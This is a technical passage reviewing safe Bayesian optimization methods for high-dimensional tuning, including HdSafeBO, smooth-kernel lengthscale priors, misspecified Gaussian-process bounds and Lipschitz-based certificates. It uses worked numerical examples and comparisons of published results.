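The cliff function shows the danger of using such a prior for g. Suppose an exact trial at (0, 0.9) returns 1, the prior mean equals the threshold and the prior variance is one. If the learned ρ₂ is 0.01, the lower bound at (0, 1) is 0.98 with a width of 2 and 0.91 with a width of 9.2, but the true value is −1. If ρ₂ is 100, the lower bound with a width of 2 is close to −1, and the optimizer does not certify the setting.

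Using the sparse prior only for f and keeping the full kernel for g avoids this problem. The change is simple to make. *Physically-Constrained Autoencoder-Assisted Bayesian Optimization for Refinement of High-Dimensional Defect-Sensitive Single Crystalline Structure* (2026) switched from ordinary Bayesian optimization to SAASBO by replacing only the prediction model.

### Different subspaces for f and g

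The directions that affect performance can differ from those that affect safety. Suppose the performance function is f = 10x₁ and the safety function is g = 1 − 2x₂ on the unit square. The active subspace of f contains only the x₁ direction, so a model of g restricted to it predicts the same value at (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1), although g is 1 at the first point and −1 at the second.

Adding the gradient matrices of f and g before choosing the directions does not reliably solve this, because the result depends on the units. Here the mean squared slopes are 100 for f and 4 for g. A rule that retains 95 per cent of the total would keep x₁ and discard x₂. The engineer should estimate a separate subspace for each function.

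### Compressing the settings themselves

HdSafeBO, the method of Wei and colleagues, learns its subspace from a collection of settings without using their values of f or g. It uses either principal component analysis (PCA) or an autoencoder, a neural network with an encoder that compresses a setting and a decoder that reconstructs it.

Moriconi, Deisenroth and Kumar (2019), in *High-dimensional Bayesian optimization using low-dimensional feature spaces*, point out that such compression may lose information useful for predicting a function. PCA discards any parameter that hardly varied in the data, and engineers may have held a parameter constant because changing it is dangerous. With PCA this mostly limits the search, because the decoder sets the discarded parameter to its average value.

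Moriconi et al. instead train the encoder together with the GP, so that the compressed coordinates help predict the objective. This creates a different risk for a safety function, because an encoder trained on safe trials can give a tested setting and an untested, unsafe one the same coordinates if nothing in the data distinguishes them.

The decoder in such a method also does not exactly reverse the encoder, so the optimizer may certify one compressed point and then run a setting that the encoder maps to a different point. Re-encoding the decoded setting and recomputing its lower bound before the trial would catch this mismatch, but it would not fix an encoder that maps safe and unsafe settings to the same point.

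### HdSafeBO's safety rule

In each round, HdSafeBO compresses all the data and fits one GP to f and one to g in the compressed space. It considers only points in a cube around the best safe setting found so far. Among these, it keeps the points that satisfy

μ(z) + βσ(z) ≥ 0

where z is the compressed point and the safety threshold is 0. It then draws a random function from the posterior of f, chooses the point where that function is highest, decodes it and runs the resulting setting.

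HdSafeBO doubles the cube's side length after a set number of consecutive successes and halves it after a set number of consecutive failures. A trial counts as a failure if it is unsafe or brings no improvement. When the cube reaches its minimum size, HdSafeBO resets it to its original size but keeps all the data.

The chosen safety probability α limits β through the condition Φ(β) ≤ 1 − α, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Wei and colleagues used β = +2 in all their experiments, which guarantees a safety probability of only 2.3 per cent. For example, the rule accepts a point whose predicted value is one standard deviation below the threshold, although the model gives it only a 16 per cent chance of being safe.

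The theorem on total violation adds little protection at this setting. Its bound is proportional to 1 − α, which is 0.98 when β = 2, so it is only 2 per cent lower than with α = 0.

In the simulated hand task described below, Wei and colleagues varied β from 0 to 16 and found similar performance, with slightly worse safety at high values. At β = 16 the rule accepts points up to 16 standard deviations below the threshold, so it must have excluded very few. Removing the local cube worsened both performance and safety, and removing the safety rule led to more unsafe trials early on. Staying near a setting known to be safe was probably more important for safety in this task than the safety rule.

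### When the compression preserves distances

Wei and colleagues base their safety guarantee on a compression that preserves distances. No linear map from D dimensions to fewer can preserve the distances between all settings, because it always sends some nonzero vector to zero. Two settings that differ by that vector have the same compressed coordinates.

Their proposition needs a weaker condition, which concerns only decoded settings. PCA meets this exactly. Its decoder computes x = m + Wz, where m is the average setting and the columns of W are perpendicular unit vectors, so

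‖x − x′‖ = ‖W(z − z′)‖ = ‖z − z′‖

With a kernel that depends only on distance, the GP on z then makes the same predictions as the full GP, as long as every measurement was taken at a decoded setting. Starting data usually come from other settings, and encoding them causes the same error as projecting old measurements onto a slice.

Suppose a starting trial lies two lengthscales from the subspace and returns 1, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. Let the GP have a squared-exponential kernel with a prior variance of 1, and let the prior mean and the safety threshold both be 0. After encoding, the GP treats the trial as a measurement at the nearest decoded setting, where the lower bound, two standard deviations below the posterior mean, becomes 0.79. Under the kernel on the full parameter space, the two settings have a correlation of only 0.14, and the lower bound at the decoded setting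 is −1.85. Even a cautious safety rule would therefore certify the decoded setting if it used the encoded data.

The error can affect most of the starting data. If 200 settings are spread at random over a box with 1,000 parameters, 50 principal components capture only about 40 per cent of their variation.

Computing the kernel from the full coordinates of all settings, as on a random slice, fixes this problem. However, distant starting trials then contribute little to the certificate.

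An autoencoder preserves distances only approximately, even among decoded settings. Wei and colleagues trained an autoencoder to preserve distances and tested it on 10,000 stimulation patterns. The correlation between original and compressed distances was 0.97, compared with 0.89 for an ordinary autoencoder. However, a high correlation over many pairs still allows large errors for a few. GP predictions also differed between the original and compressed spaces, though training to preserve distances reduced the average difference in the predicted mean by 41 per cent.

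### Results in simulation

On the random functions with 1,000 parameters, 81 per cent of HdSafeBO's trials were safe, compared with 77 or 78 per cent for the other methods. The safety threshold was −0.75, so if the functions had the usual prior mean of zero and variance of one, a setting picked at random would be safe 77 per cent of the time. Over the 300 trials after the starting data, random picks would accumulate a total violation of about 39. The other methods' totals were between 37 and 40, so they were hardly safer than random selection, while HdSafeBO's total was 27.

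The other methods did little better when Wei and colleagues ran them in the same compressed space, where 77 to 79 per cent of their trials were safe. Wei and colleagues describe that space as PCA with 50 components in the main text but as a random linear projection in the appendix, so it is unclear how much this test shows about learned subspaces.

In the largest task, a simulated human hand with 55 muscles had to turn a bottle upright and hold it. A linear controller computed the muscle activations from 65 observed quantities, so it had 55 × 65 = 3,575 parameters. PCA reduced the 55 activations to five patterns of muscles acting together, which left the controller with 5 × 65 = 325 parameters. A trial was unsafe if the bottle hit the ground too fast.

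No competing method improved the controller in the original space. In the reduced space, HdSafeBO learned faster than the others and chose fewer unsafe controllers. A controller counted as unsafe only if its landing speed exceeded the average under random sampling.

To find the muscle patterns, Wei and colleagues first trained another learning algorithm for 150,000 simulated steps, ran it for 1,000 episodes and applied PCA to more than 107,000 recorded activations. This requires only computation in a simulator, but collecting the same data on a physical system would itself require a safe method.

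The original spinal stimulation problem had only 17 variables, which were the current and the states of 16 electrode contacts. Wei and colleagues converted each setting to a 728-pixel image of the electric field and used the autoencoder to compress the image to 16 numbers. This barely reduced the number of variables, but it produced a continuous space in which similar fields lie close together.

In simulations targeting two muscles, HdSafeBO was safer than the competing methods with safety constraints. It also found slightly better patterns than two random-embedding methods that ran without safety constraints. But the simulator replaced each decoded image with the nearest unused pattern in a database, so the pattern it evaluated could differ from the one HdSafeBO had accepted. On a patient, the replacement pattern would need a separate safety check.

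### The trials with a patient

Of the 504 trials with the paraplegic patient, the algorithm chose 441 and the therapist chose the rest. The algorithm chose all three unsafe settings, so 0.7 per cent of its choices were unsafe. If the trials were independent, this would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2 per cent.

β was again 2, so the guarantee allowed nearly every trial to be unsafe and cannot explain the much lower observed rate of unsafe trials. The therapists' restrictions on the electrodes, the familiar starting settings and the local search probably account for most of the difference. Each stimulation lasted only 0.8 seconds, and the patient and therapists scored its safety under continuous supervision. The study supports using the method when experts have already restricted the settings to a fairly safe range, but it involved one patient and had no comparison group.

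### Later methods

No later version of HdSafeBO seems to have appeared, and no 2025 or 2026 method seems to combine a learned subspace with a stronger safety guarantee. Work on optimization without safety limits has continued. *SABLE* (Bodin, Kreusser and colleagues, 2026) addresses the compressed spaces of generative models. These can have tens of thousands of dimensions, more than the number of trials that can be run. The method fits an affine function (a constant plus one slope per dimension) and treats any curvature as model error.

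SABLE lets the search go beyond a learned subspace. A schedule sets how far each new trial moves outside the span of the earlier data, because the usual selection rule can explore too little there. Bodin and colleagues report high sample efficiency and much faster decisions when there are many trials. A safe version would have to certify each step outside the span without any earlier measurements of the slope in that direction.

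## Smooth kernels without explicit structure

The methods described so far handle many parameters by leaving something out, such as interactions between parameters or most search directions. Since 2024, several studies of optimization without safety limits have found that an ordinary GP over all the parameters often performs just as well if its lengthscales are long enough.

### Lengthscales that grow with the number of parameters

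The distance between two random settings grows in proportion to √D, but common software favours short lengthscales however many parameters there are. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, blame this mismatch for the poor reputation of ordinary GPs. Under a squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale ℓ, two settings a distance r apart have correlation exp(−r²/2ℓ²). In a unit cube with 100 parameters, the centre is 5 from every corner, so with ℓ = 0.5 their correlation is exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². With ℓ = 0.5√D, which is 5 here, the correlation is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61, for any number of parameters.

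Short lengthscales leave the model uninformed even with a lot of data. With ℓ = 0.5 and 24 parameters, Hvarfner and his co-authors found that 5,000 evenly spread measurements were still practically uncorrelated. To fix this, they change only the prior on each lengthscale, giving ln ℓ a normal distribution with mean √2 + ½ ln D and standard deviation √3, where D is the number of parameters. The optimizer still fits one lengthscale per parameter as usual. For 100 parameters, the prior peaks at about 2, but 79 per cent of its probability lies above 10. At a lengthscale of 10, moving a parameter across its whole range lowers the correlation by only half a per cent.

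Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Standard Gaussian Process Can Be Excellent for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, trace the failure to the fitting procedure. Software adjusts the lengthscales by following the gradient of the likelihood from a starting value. If that value is too short, the correlations between distant settings are so small that the gradient is numerically zero and the lengthscales never move. With a starting value of 0.5, the squared-exponential kernel failed in this way at 200 or more parameters, and the Matérn kernel, whose correlations fall more slowly, failed at 400 or more. Starting from √D prevented the problem for both.

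### How well smooth models optimize

Hvarfner and colleagues tested five large problems: a vehicle design with 124 parameters, two machine-learning models with 180 and 388, and controllers for a simulated ant and humanoid with 888 and 6,392. They compared the ordinary GP with methods including SAASBO, TuRBO, which searches a box around the best setting and resizes it during the search, and an additive method that uses random trees. The ordinary GP did best on both machine-learning models and the humanoid. SAASBO did best on the vehicle and on most test functions where only a few parameters mattered. On the ant, a method that starts in a low-dimensional slice had an advantage because its initial trials fell near the centre, where good settings lay.

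Xu and colleagues found similar results on 11 problems with 30 to 388 parameters. A GP with a Matérn kernel, or with a squared-exponential kernel whose lengthscales were initialized at √D, was consistently among the best methods.

*We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the extreme case of smoothness, a linear kernel. A plain linear model failed on many of the six problems, which had 60 to 6,392 parameters and a budget of 1,000 trials. Its predictions and uncertainty both grow towards the edge of the box, so the optimizer kept selecting corners. Mapping the settings onto a sphere before applying the kernel fixed this, and the model then matched the best methods, including the GP of Hvarfner and colleagues.

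*Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (Tang, Muthyala and Paulson, 2026) replaced the separate lengthscales with a single shared one. In matched tests, the shared lengthscale gave significantly better final values on eight of 12 problems (one-sided test, not corrected for multiple comparisons). The eight included random functions whose true lengthscales differed between parameters. Separate lengthscales did better only when those differences were extreme, spanning a factor of 199, and possibly on the 388-parameter model, where they gave better results in eight of ten runs.

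These results weaken the case for assuming structure merely because a problem has many parameters. Hvarfner and colleagues still expect specialized methods to do better where an engineer knows the structure is present. The benchmarks also overlap heavily. In *BO4Mob*, Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025) criticize the field for relying on a narrow range of tests, including standard functions with no noise or constraints. They propose estimating travel demand on real road networks as a test instead. Their largest problem has 10,100 parameters, and one simulation takes about 11 hours.

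### Assuming that g is nearly flat

A long lengthscale is itself an assumption, though a less visible one than additivity. Hvarfner and colleagues describe it as assuming that each parameter has a relatively small effect. For a safety function, the norm bound B makes this precise. If k(x, x) = 1, then

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ ‖g‖ √(2 − 2k(x, x′))

With B = 2 and ℓ = 5, moving one parameter across its whole range can change g by at most 0.40, whatever values the other 99 parameters are held at. With only four parameters, the same scaling rule gives ℓ = 1 and a limit of 1.8. Adding 96 parameters to the search therefore reduces the assumed limit on the effect of each original parameter to less than a quarter of its previous value, even though the machine has not changed.

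A sharp drop violates this assumption. Suppose g equals 1, 1 and −1 at three settings spaced 0.1 apart along a line, as the earlier cliff function does between x₂ = 0.8 and x₂ = 1. The second difference, the outer two values minus twice the middle one, is −2. Writing k(r) for the correlation at distance r, the same argument as for two settings gives

‖g‖ ≥ 2 / √(6 + 2k(0.2) − 8k(0.1))

This holds for any function that takes those three values, however smooth it is between them. For small spacings, the bound grows as the square of the lengthscale, so a lengthscale ten times as long requires a norm about 100 times as large.

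The table compares the two lengthscales in the cube with 100 parameters. The certificates come from one precise trial at the centre, which returns 1. The prior mean and the threshold are 0, the prior variance is 1 and the confidence width is 2. In the last row, g falls from 1 to −1 as one parameter rises from 0.9 to its limit of 1.

| | ℓ = 0.5 | ℓ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance that the trial certifies | 0.24 | 2.4 |
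| Largest effect of one parameter if B = 2 | 2.6 | 0.40 |
| Smallest norm that allows the sharp drop | 29 | 2,900 |
| Lower bound on g past the drop (true value −1) | −0.98 | 0.80 |

With the long lengthscale, one trial certifies settings where 22 parameters have moved together from the centre to their limits, whereas with the short one it does not certify moving even a single parameter halfway to its limit. This is why a smooth model can make rapid progress, but it also leads the model to certify a setting past the drop, where the true value is 20 posterior standard deviations below the prediction. The model would certify that setting even with a confidence width of 9.2.

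If B is large enough to allow for the drop, the long lengthscale does worse than the short one. Without noise, a trial with a margin of one certifies settings up to a distance of about ℓ/B. With the norms in the table, that distance is at most 0.017 for ℓ = 0.5 and 0.0017 for ℓ = 5. A long lengthscale therefore speeds up the search only with a small B, which assumes that g has no sharp drops. The violations on Duivenvoorden and colleagues' quadrotor show the risk of this assumption in practice.

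Long lengthscales also make a missing interaction hard to detect. In the four-corner example, let c be the correlation between neighbouring corners. After exact measurements of 1 at three corners, a squared-exponential kernel predicts 2c − c² at the fourth, with standard deviation 1 − c². With ℓ = 5, c is 0.98, the prediction is 1.00 and the standard deviation is 0.04. At a width of 9.2, the lower bound at the fourth corner is 0.64, although g is −1 there. With ℓ = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.98, and the optimizer does not certify the corner. A very smooth kernel therefore behaves almost like a first-order additive one. It allows the interaction, but an interaction of this size is 50 standard deviations from its mean.

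### Linear kernels as additive kernels

A linear kernel rules the interaction out completely. It has the form

k(x, x′) = b₀ + b₁ Σᵢ xᵢxᵢ′

which is a constant plus a sum of one-parameter kernels, so it is a first-order additive kernel whose parts are straight lines. It can represent only functions of the form a + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, for which every interaction contrast is zero. It cannot represent curvature in a single parameter either. With 100 parameters, 101 exact and suitably placed measurements determine such a function everywhere, and the posterior standard deviation is then zero throughout the box, including beyond any cliff.

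The spherical version is slightly more flexible. Doumont and colleagues first divide the parameters by their lengthscales to get a vector z, then compute

P(z) = (2z, ‖z‖² − 1) / (‖z‖² + 1)

and apply the linear kernel to P(z). Because ‖z‖ involves all the parameters, the model is no longer exactly additive. But 100 parameters form 4,950 pairs, and the mapping adds only one coordinate, so it cannot fit the pairs separately. Suppose two parameters move from the centre to their limits while the others have typical values. With the usual √D scaling, an interaction contrast of −2 requires a norm of at least 560, compared with 67 for a squared-exponential kernel on the same scaled parameters. Doumont and colleagues themselves call the model approximately linear in the original parameters.

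They also found that both linear models predicted random settings less accurately than a squared-exponential GP on most problems. All three were about equally accurate on settings that an optimizer chose later in its run, possibly because the optimizer stays in small regions where a linear function is a good approximation. A model can therefore guide a search well while being wrong about most of the space, but such a model is not good enough for a safety certificate.

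A safe optimizer could use local linearity if it also had a limit on curvature. If the gradient of g changes by at most M per unit of distance, then at a distance r from the seed, g differs from its linear approximation at the seed by at most ½Mr². For g = 1 − 2x₁x₂, M is 2 and the linear approximation is constant at 1, so every setting within a distance of 1 is safe. No larger radius would be safe, because g reaches zero at (0.71, 0.71), which is at a distance of 1. With the rate limit used earlier, the certified radius was only 0.35. But the engineer would have to know M in advance, and measuring the gradient takes at least D + 1 trials near the seed, or more if there is noise.

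### Fitting lengthscales to safe trials

All four optimization studies fit lengthscales during the search, which the safety theorem does not allow. Tang and colleagues show that the data may constrain them only weakly. With a squared-exponential or Matérn kernel, the likelihood depends on the lengthscales only through the weighted distances between pairs of tested settings. Ten trials make 45 pairs, so with more than 45 parameters, some changes to the lengthscales always leave the likelihood the same but can alter the predictions at new settings.

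A two-parameter example shows the danger. Suppose the parameters have always moved together, and noise-free trials at (0, 0) and (1, 1) both returned 1. Lengthscales of 1 and 1 fit these data as well as lengthscales of 10 and about 0.71. At (1, 0), where only the first parameter has moved, the lower bound, set two standard deviations below the mean, is −0.47 with the first pair and 0.80 with the second. If g is 1 − 2(x₁ − x₂)², the true value there is −1. A prior can favour one pair over the other, but the data provide no basis for that choice. The prior of Hvarfner and colleagues favours long lengthscales.

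Sharing one lengthscale removes this ambiguity and here prevents the mistake, but it assumes that all parameters affect g on the same scale. If g changes abruptly along one parameter and gradually along the other 99, a lengthscale that suits the 99 will be far too long for the first.

A long fitted lengthscale also affects which settings the optimizer tries. Hvarfner and colleagues note that when a parameter has almost no effect on the model's predictions, the optimizer may move it to the edge of its range, because the model treats the new setting as almost identical to a tested one. For x₂ in the earlier cliff function, the upper edge is unsafe.

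### Performance without a count of violations

The four studies compared methods by the best objective value they found, not by how many trials violated a constraint. Each run began with 10 to 30 initial trials, most of them spread across the whole box without a safety check. For the vehicle problem, Xu and colleagues and Tang and colleagues turned the constraints into a penalty on the objective, as Eriksson and Jankowiak had done.

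These results support using a smooth kernel for f when g has its own model, since a wrong assumption about f then only wastes trials. The lengthscales for g need to be justified by knowledge of the machine, such as a known limit on how fast the safety signal can change. If such knowledge justifies only ℓ = 0.5, the search will be slow, since even the straight-line distance from the centre of the cube to a corner is 21 times the distance that the first trial certifies as safe.

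## When the unsafe region lies outside the modelled subspace

Using a long lengthscale for a parameter means assuming that it has little effect on g, and leaving the parameter out of the model means assuming that it has none. The optimizer cannot test either assumption without running trials that change the parameter.

### Two functions with the same data

Suppose a machine has two parameters between 0 and 1, the safety threshold is 0, and every trial so far has kept x₂ at 0. One possible safety function is

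g_A(x₁, x₂) = exp(−2x₁²)

which does not depend on x₂ and is safe everywhere. Another is

g_B(x₁, x₂) = exp(−2x₁²) h(x₂), where h(x₂) = 1.157 [exp(−2x₂²) − exp(−2(1 − x₂)²)]

The factor h decreases from 1 at x₂ = 0 to −1 at x₂ = 1 and crosses zero at x₂ = 0.5, so every setting with x₂ above 0.5 is unsafe. g_A and g_B are equal on the slice x₂ = 0.

While the optimizer stays on this slice, its measurements have the same distribution under both functions. So do its decisions, including its choice of the first point off the slice. It is therefore as likely to jump to x₂ = 0.8 on a machine described by g_B as on one described by g_A.

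Taking a smaller first step does not help, because a third function could match g_A on the slice and be unsafe everywhere else. The probability of an unsafe trial under that function equals the probability that the optimizer leaves the slice under g_A. To be safe with probability 1 − δ under both functions, the optimizer may leave the slice with probability at most δ. No algorithm that leaves based on the data alone can meet this condition.

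Only an assumption about both parameters, made before the trials, can separate the functions. For example, if the engineer knows that g changes by at most 3 per unit of x₂, then g cannot fall from 1 to 0 in less than a third of the range, so a step of 0.3 from (0, 0) is safe.

*Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Ilija Bogunovic and Andreas Krause) uses a similar construction for optimization without safety constraints. The function is zero everywhere except at a single point, where it is higher, so any algorithm almost surely measures only zeros and misses the maximum. In safe optimization, the function may instead drop where the model doesn't predict it, and the optimizer may then evaluate an unsafe point.

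### Four designs on one example

The full model uses a squared-exponential kernel with a lengthscale of 0.5 for both parameters, a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1. The true function, g_B, is a weighted sum of two copies of this kernel, centred at (0, 0) and (0, 1). Its norm is 1.5, so a confidence width of 2 is valid without noise. The projected model uses the same kernel on x₁ alone. The table shows the lower bounds on g after one exact trial at (0, 0), which returns 1.

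| Model of g | Settings searched | Lower bound at (0, 0.2), true value 0.75 | Lower bound at (0, 0.6), true value −0.28 | Trials stay safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | All | 0.15 | −1.26 | Yes |
| Full | Only x₂ = 0 | 0.15 | −1.26 | Yes |
| Projected | Only x₂ = 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Projected | All | 1 | 1 | No |

With the full model and a full search, the optimizer can raise x₂ in certified steps but never past 0.5. The operator can later use any certified setting. But the number of trials becomes impractical if there are 98 more parameters like x₂.

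Keeping the full model but searching only the slice avoids most of those trials and still allows settings off the slice to be assessed. If x₂ drifts to 0.2 during operation while x₁ is 0, the certificate covers the new setting. At x₁ = 0.8 the margin is only 0.28, and an exact trial there covers a drift in x₂ of at most 0.07.

The projected model takes its kernel from the full model, so it gives the same lower bounds on the slice and is just as safe during tuning. But if someone later changes x₂ and moves to (0, 0.6), the software still reports a margin of 1, although that setting is unsafe.

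Using the projected model everywhere makes the trials themselves unsafe. The model's predictions of g don't depend on x₂, so the choice of x₂ depends only on the objective f. If f rises with x₂, the optimizer may run (0, 1) on its second trial, where g is −1. The model then has two measurements, 1 and −1, for two points it represents as a single setting. It fits the difference as noise and predicts 0 for both points.

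### Widening the bound for a nearly correct model

An engineer may know that a model is wrong but have reason to think it is nearly right. Bogunovic and Krause assume that some function g̃ in the model's space has norm at most B and lies within ε of the true function g at every setting. Each measurement of g is then a measurement of g̃ plus an error between −ε and ε.

Let w be the vector of weights that the posterior mean at x places on the t measurements. The errors shift the mean by their weighted sum, which is at most ε√t ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean norm. The posterior variance σ² includes s²‖w‖² from measurement noise with standard deviation s, so ‖w‖ is at most σ/s. The mean therefore shifts by at most ε√t σ/s, a bound that Bogunovic and Krause prove with a different argument.

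They widen the confidence interval by this amount. Safety needs one more correction, because g can be lower than g̃ by ε. The optimizer should accept a setting only if

μ − (β + ε√t/s) σ − ε ≥ h

The two corrections hold with certainty, so the whole bound is valid with the same probability as the original one, 1 − δ.

In the four-corner example, g is 1 − 2x₁x₂ and the closest additive function is 1.5 − x₁ − x₂. It is wrong by 0.5 at every corner, so ε is 0.5. After one trial at each of the three safe corners, the additive model predicts 1 at the unsafe corner. With very little noise, its standard deviation there is √3 s. The widened interval subtracts 0.5 × √3 × √3 = 1.5, and the final term subtracts another 0.5. Together they subtract 4ε = 2, which lowers the bound from 1 to −1, the true value there.

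The same correction also rejects settings that the optimizer has measured as safe. At (1, 0), the standard deviation is about s after the three trials, so the correction is 0.5 × √3 + 0.5 = 1.37, which exceeds the value of 1 that a nearly exact trial returned there. With this correction, the optimizer would never have reached (1, 0), because after a single trial at the seed, the correction there is already 2ε = 1, the whole margin, and the lower bound at every other setting is worse. Making an additive model this inaccurate safe therefore prevents the optimizer from exploring beyond the seed.

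The optimizer can start with a smaller ε, but the extra width still grows with the square root of the number of trials. For ε = 0.05 and s = 0.1, the extra width is 0.5 after one trial, 5 after 100 and 10 after 400. A more precise sensor makes the extra width larger, because the formula divides by s.

Part of this growth comes from the derivation rather than from the model's error. The shift of the mean is at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which software can calculate for each setting. At the unsafe corner the weights are −1, 1 and 1. If the optimizer measures the seed 98 times and the other two corners once each, the −1 is spread over 98 measurements, but the sum stays at 3. The correction is still 4ε = 2, while the formula with √t gives 7.6.

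Even this tighter correction becomes large with many parameters. Predicting g when all ten parameters have changed puts a weight of 1 on each of ten measurements and −9 on the seed, so the correction is 20ε. For the earlier ten-parameter function with 45 small interactions, the best additive approximation has an ε of 0.625, so the correction is 12.5, nearly three times the actual error of 4.5.

*Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran, 2026) shows that a wrong model need not add as much regret in ordinary optimization as an earlier bound allowed. In that bound, the term due to the wrong model grows as nε√γₙ after n trials. Maran's algorithm reduces this term to nε for many kernels by splitting the domain into regions, so that an error in one region no longer affects predictions everywhere. This result bounds regret, but a safety certificate would need a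 comparable limit on the error at each setting it accepts.

### Where ε could come from

Trials on a slice cannot determine ε for settings off that slice. The trial data are the same whether the true function is g_A or g_B, but for a model that uses only x₁, ε is 0 under g_A and 1 under g_B. Under g_B, the true values at x₁ = 0 range from −1 to 1, so even the best single prediction, 0, has an error of up to 1.

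More generally, if a model leaves out some parameters, ε is at least half the largest change those parameters can cause in g. The correction is at least 2ε even at a setting measured exactly, so it is at least as large as that change. A corrected projected model can therefore certify a setting only if the setting's margin exceeds the largest effect the ignored parameters have anywhere in the domain.

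Bogunovic and Krause also give an algorithm that does not need to know ε and still achieves nearly the same regret bound. In each phase, it measures the most uncertain settings and then eliminates settings that appear clearly worse than others. It may wrongly eliminate the best setting, but they prove that a nearly as good one remains. This approach does not work for safe optimization, because the algorithm begins by measuring uncertain settings anywhere in the domain.

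A simulator is a more promising source because it can run unsafe settings without damage. The engineer can compare simulated values of g with the best approximation in the model's space and take the largest gap, but must then add a bound on the difference between the simulator and the machine. A search over sampled settings can miss a narrow dip, so the largest gap found is not an upper bound by itself.

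Physical knowledge can provide bounds on the effects of individual parameters. If each of 96 ignored parameters can change g by at most 0.002, together they can change it by at most about 0.19. Losing that much safety margin would be acceptable on many machines. An engineer who can only justify a bound of 0.02 per parameter has to give up a margin of about 1.9.

### Heuristic widths and unknown norms

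A model that includes every parameter can still have the wrong error bars, which can lead to unsafe trials. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues measured how often the error bars fail. They generated 100 one-parameter functions, each with norm 10, from the function space of a squared-exponential kernel, and fitted a GP to each of 10,000 random data sets per function. With a confidence width of 2, the interval failed to contain the whole function for 27 per cent of the data sets on average.

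They also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function, starting from two safe settings. One version used a constant width of 2, as many implementations do. The other, which they call Real-β-SafeOpt, calculates the width from the settings actually run:

β = B + (R/s) √(ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(1/δ))

R and K have the same meaning as before. The determinant replaces the information gain. The information gain is computed for the most informative settings possible, so using the determinant usually gives a narrower interval that is still valid. δ was 0.01. The last row of the table is for LoSBO, their method that certifies settings without using the GP.

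| Method | Runs that did not start | Runs with an unsafe trial | Unsafe runs on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, width 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

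The results for the worst function matter more than the averages, because SafeOpt's guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately. With B set to a quarter of the true norm, 0.86 per cent of all runs were unsafe, which is within the 1 per cent that δ = 0.01 permits, but on one function the rate was more than 13 times that limit. Choosing B generously avoided violations but prevented most runs from starting.

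A lengthscale four times too long also caused violations, reportedly in 12.57 per cent of all runs and in 943 out of 10,000 runs for the worst function. At least one of these figures must be wrong, since the worst function cannot have a lower violation rate than the average. When Fiedler's group used the wrong type of kernel with the right lengthscale, performance hardly changed, and they suspect the lengthscale matters more than the type of kernel. Leaving a parameter out of a model is equivalent to giving it an infinite lengthscale.

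Engineers have no reliable way to choose the norm bound B. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) consider assuming a finite norm harmless in most cases, but they know of no way to derive a numerical bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. Newer methods still rely on such bounds. *Optimal Parameter Adaptation for Safety-Critical Control via Safe Barrier Bayesian Optimization* (2025), for example, assumes a bounded norm for each constraint. Its guarantee for q constraints holds with probability (1 − δ)^q, which is 86 per cent for three constraints at δ = 0.05.

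In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the norm from data and provide statistical guarantees for the estimate. They used the method to tune control policies in simulators and on a real inverted pendulum, and report better performance, safety and scalability than existing methods.

Engineers cannot guess the norm well, and estimating it removes the need to, but trials on a slice cannot determine the norm over all parameters. For example, the function exp(−2x₁² − 2x₂²), a single copy of the kernel used earlier, is safe everywhere and equals g_B wherever x₂ = 0, but its norm is 1 and the norm of g_B is 1.5. Any estimate based on trials with x₂ = 0 has the same distribution for both functions, so a guarantee for the estimate must also assume something about g where there are no trials.

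### Certifying settings with a slope limit

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, assumes only that g changes by at most L per unit of distance and that the noise never exceeds E. A measurement y at a safe setting x then certifies every setting x′ for which

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

The certificate holds because the true value at x is at least y − E, and moving to x′ lowers it by at most L times the distance. The original SafeOpt also used L, but started from the GP's lower bound, so a wrong kernel could invalidate the certificate. In LoSBO, the GP is used only to choose among certified settings, so an engineer can refit its lengthscales during the search, or even leave parameters out of the GP, without affecting safety.

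This protects against ignored directions because the distance includes every parameter. For g_B, L = 3 is a valid limit. After an exact trial at (0, 0), the rule certifies settings with x₂ up to 0.33 and rejects larger values, even if the GP does not model x₂. The guarantee is also certain rather than probabilistic, as long as L and E are correct.

LoSBO had no violations in the tests above and the best final performance. The comparison favoured it in one respect, because Fiedler's group calculated a slightly conservative L from the known functions. One version of Real-β-SafeOpt also received the true norm, but an engineer has a better chance of estimating a slope limit than a norm. However, LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of exploring the reachable safe set.

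A variant called LoS-GP-UCB avoids the grid. The certified region is a union of balls around the trials, and the algorithm searches each ball separately for the setting with the highest upper bound on f. Fiedler's group tested it on the same functions they used for the line searches, with two, six and ten parameters, but compared it only with random search. They found L by evaluating each function on a fine grid, which is impossible on a physical machine.

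The ten-parameter function, a Gaussian peak, is also unusually easy for this rule. It never changes faster than 1.72 per unit of distance. The runs started 0.48 from the peak, where the function's value was 0.4. With the threshold of 0.1 from the SafeCtrlBO tests, the first trial certifies a ball of radius 0.17, which reaches more than a third of the way to the peak. As in the line-search tests, better settings are also safer, so the balls grow as the search improves.

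### A test on a car

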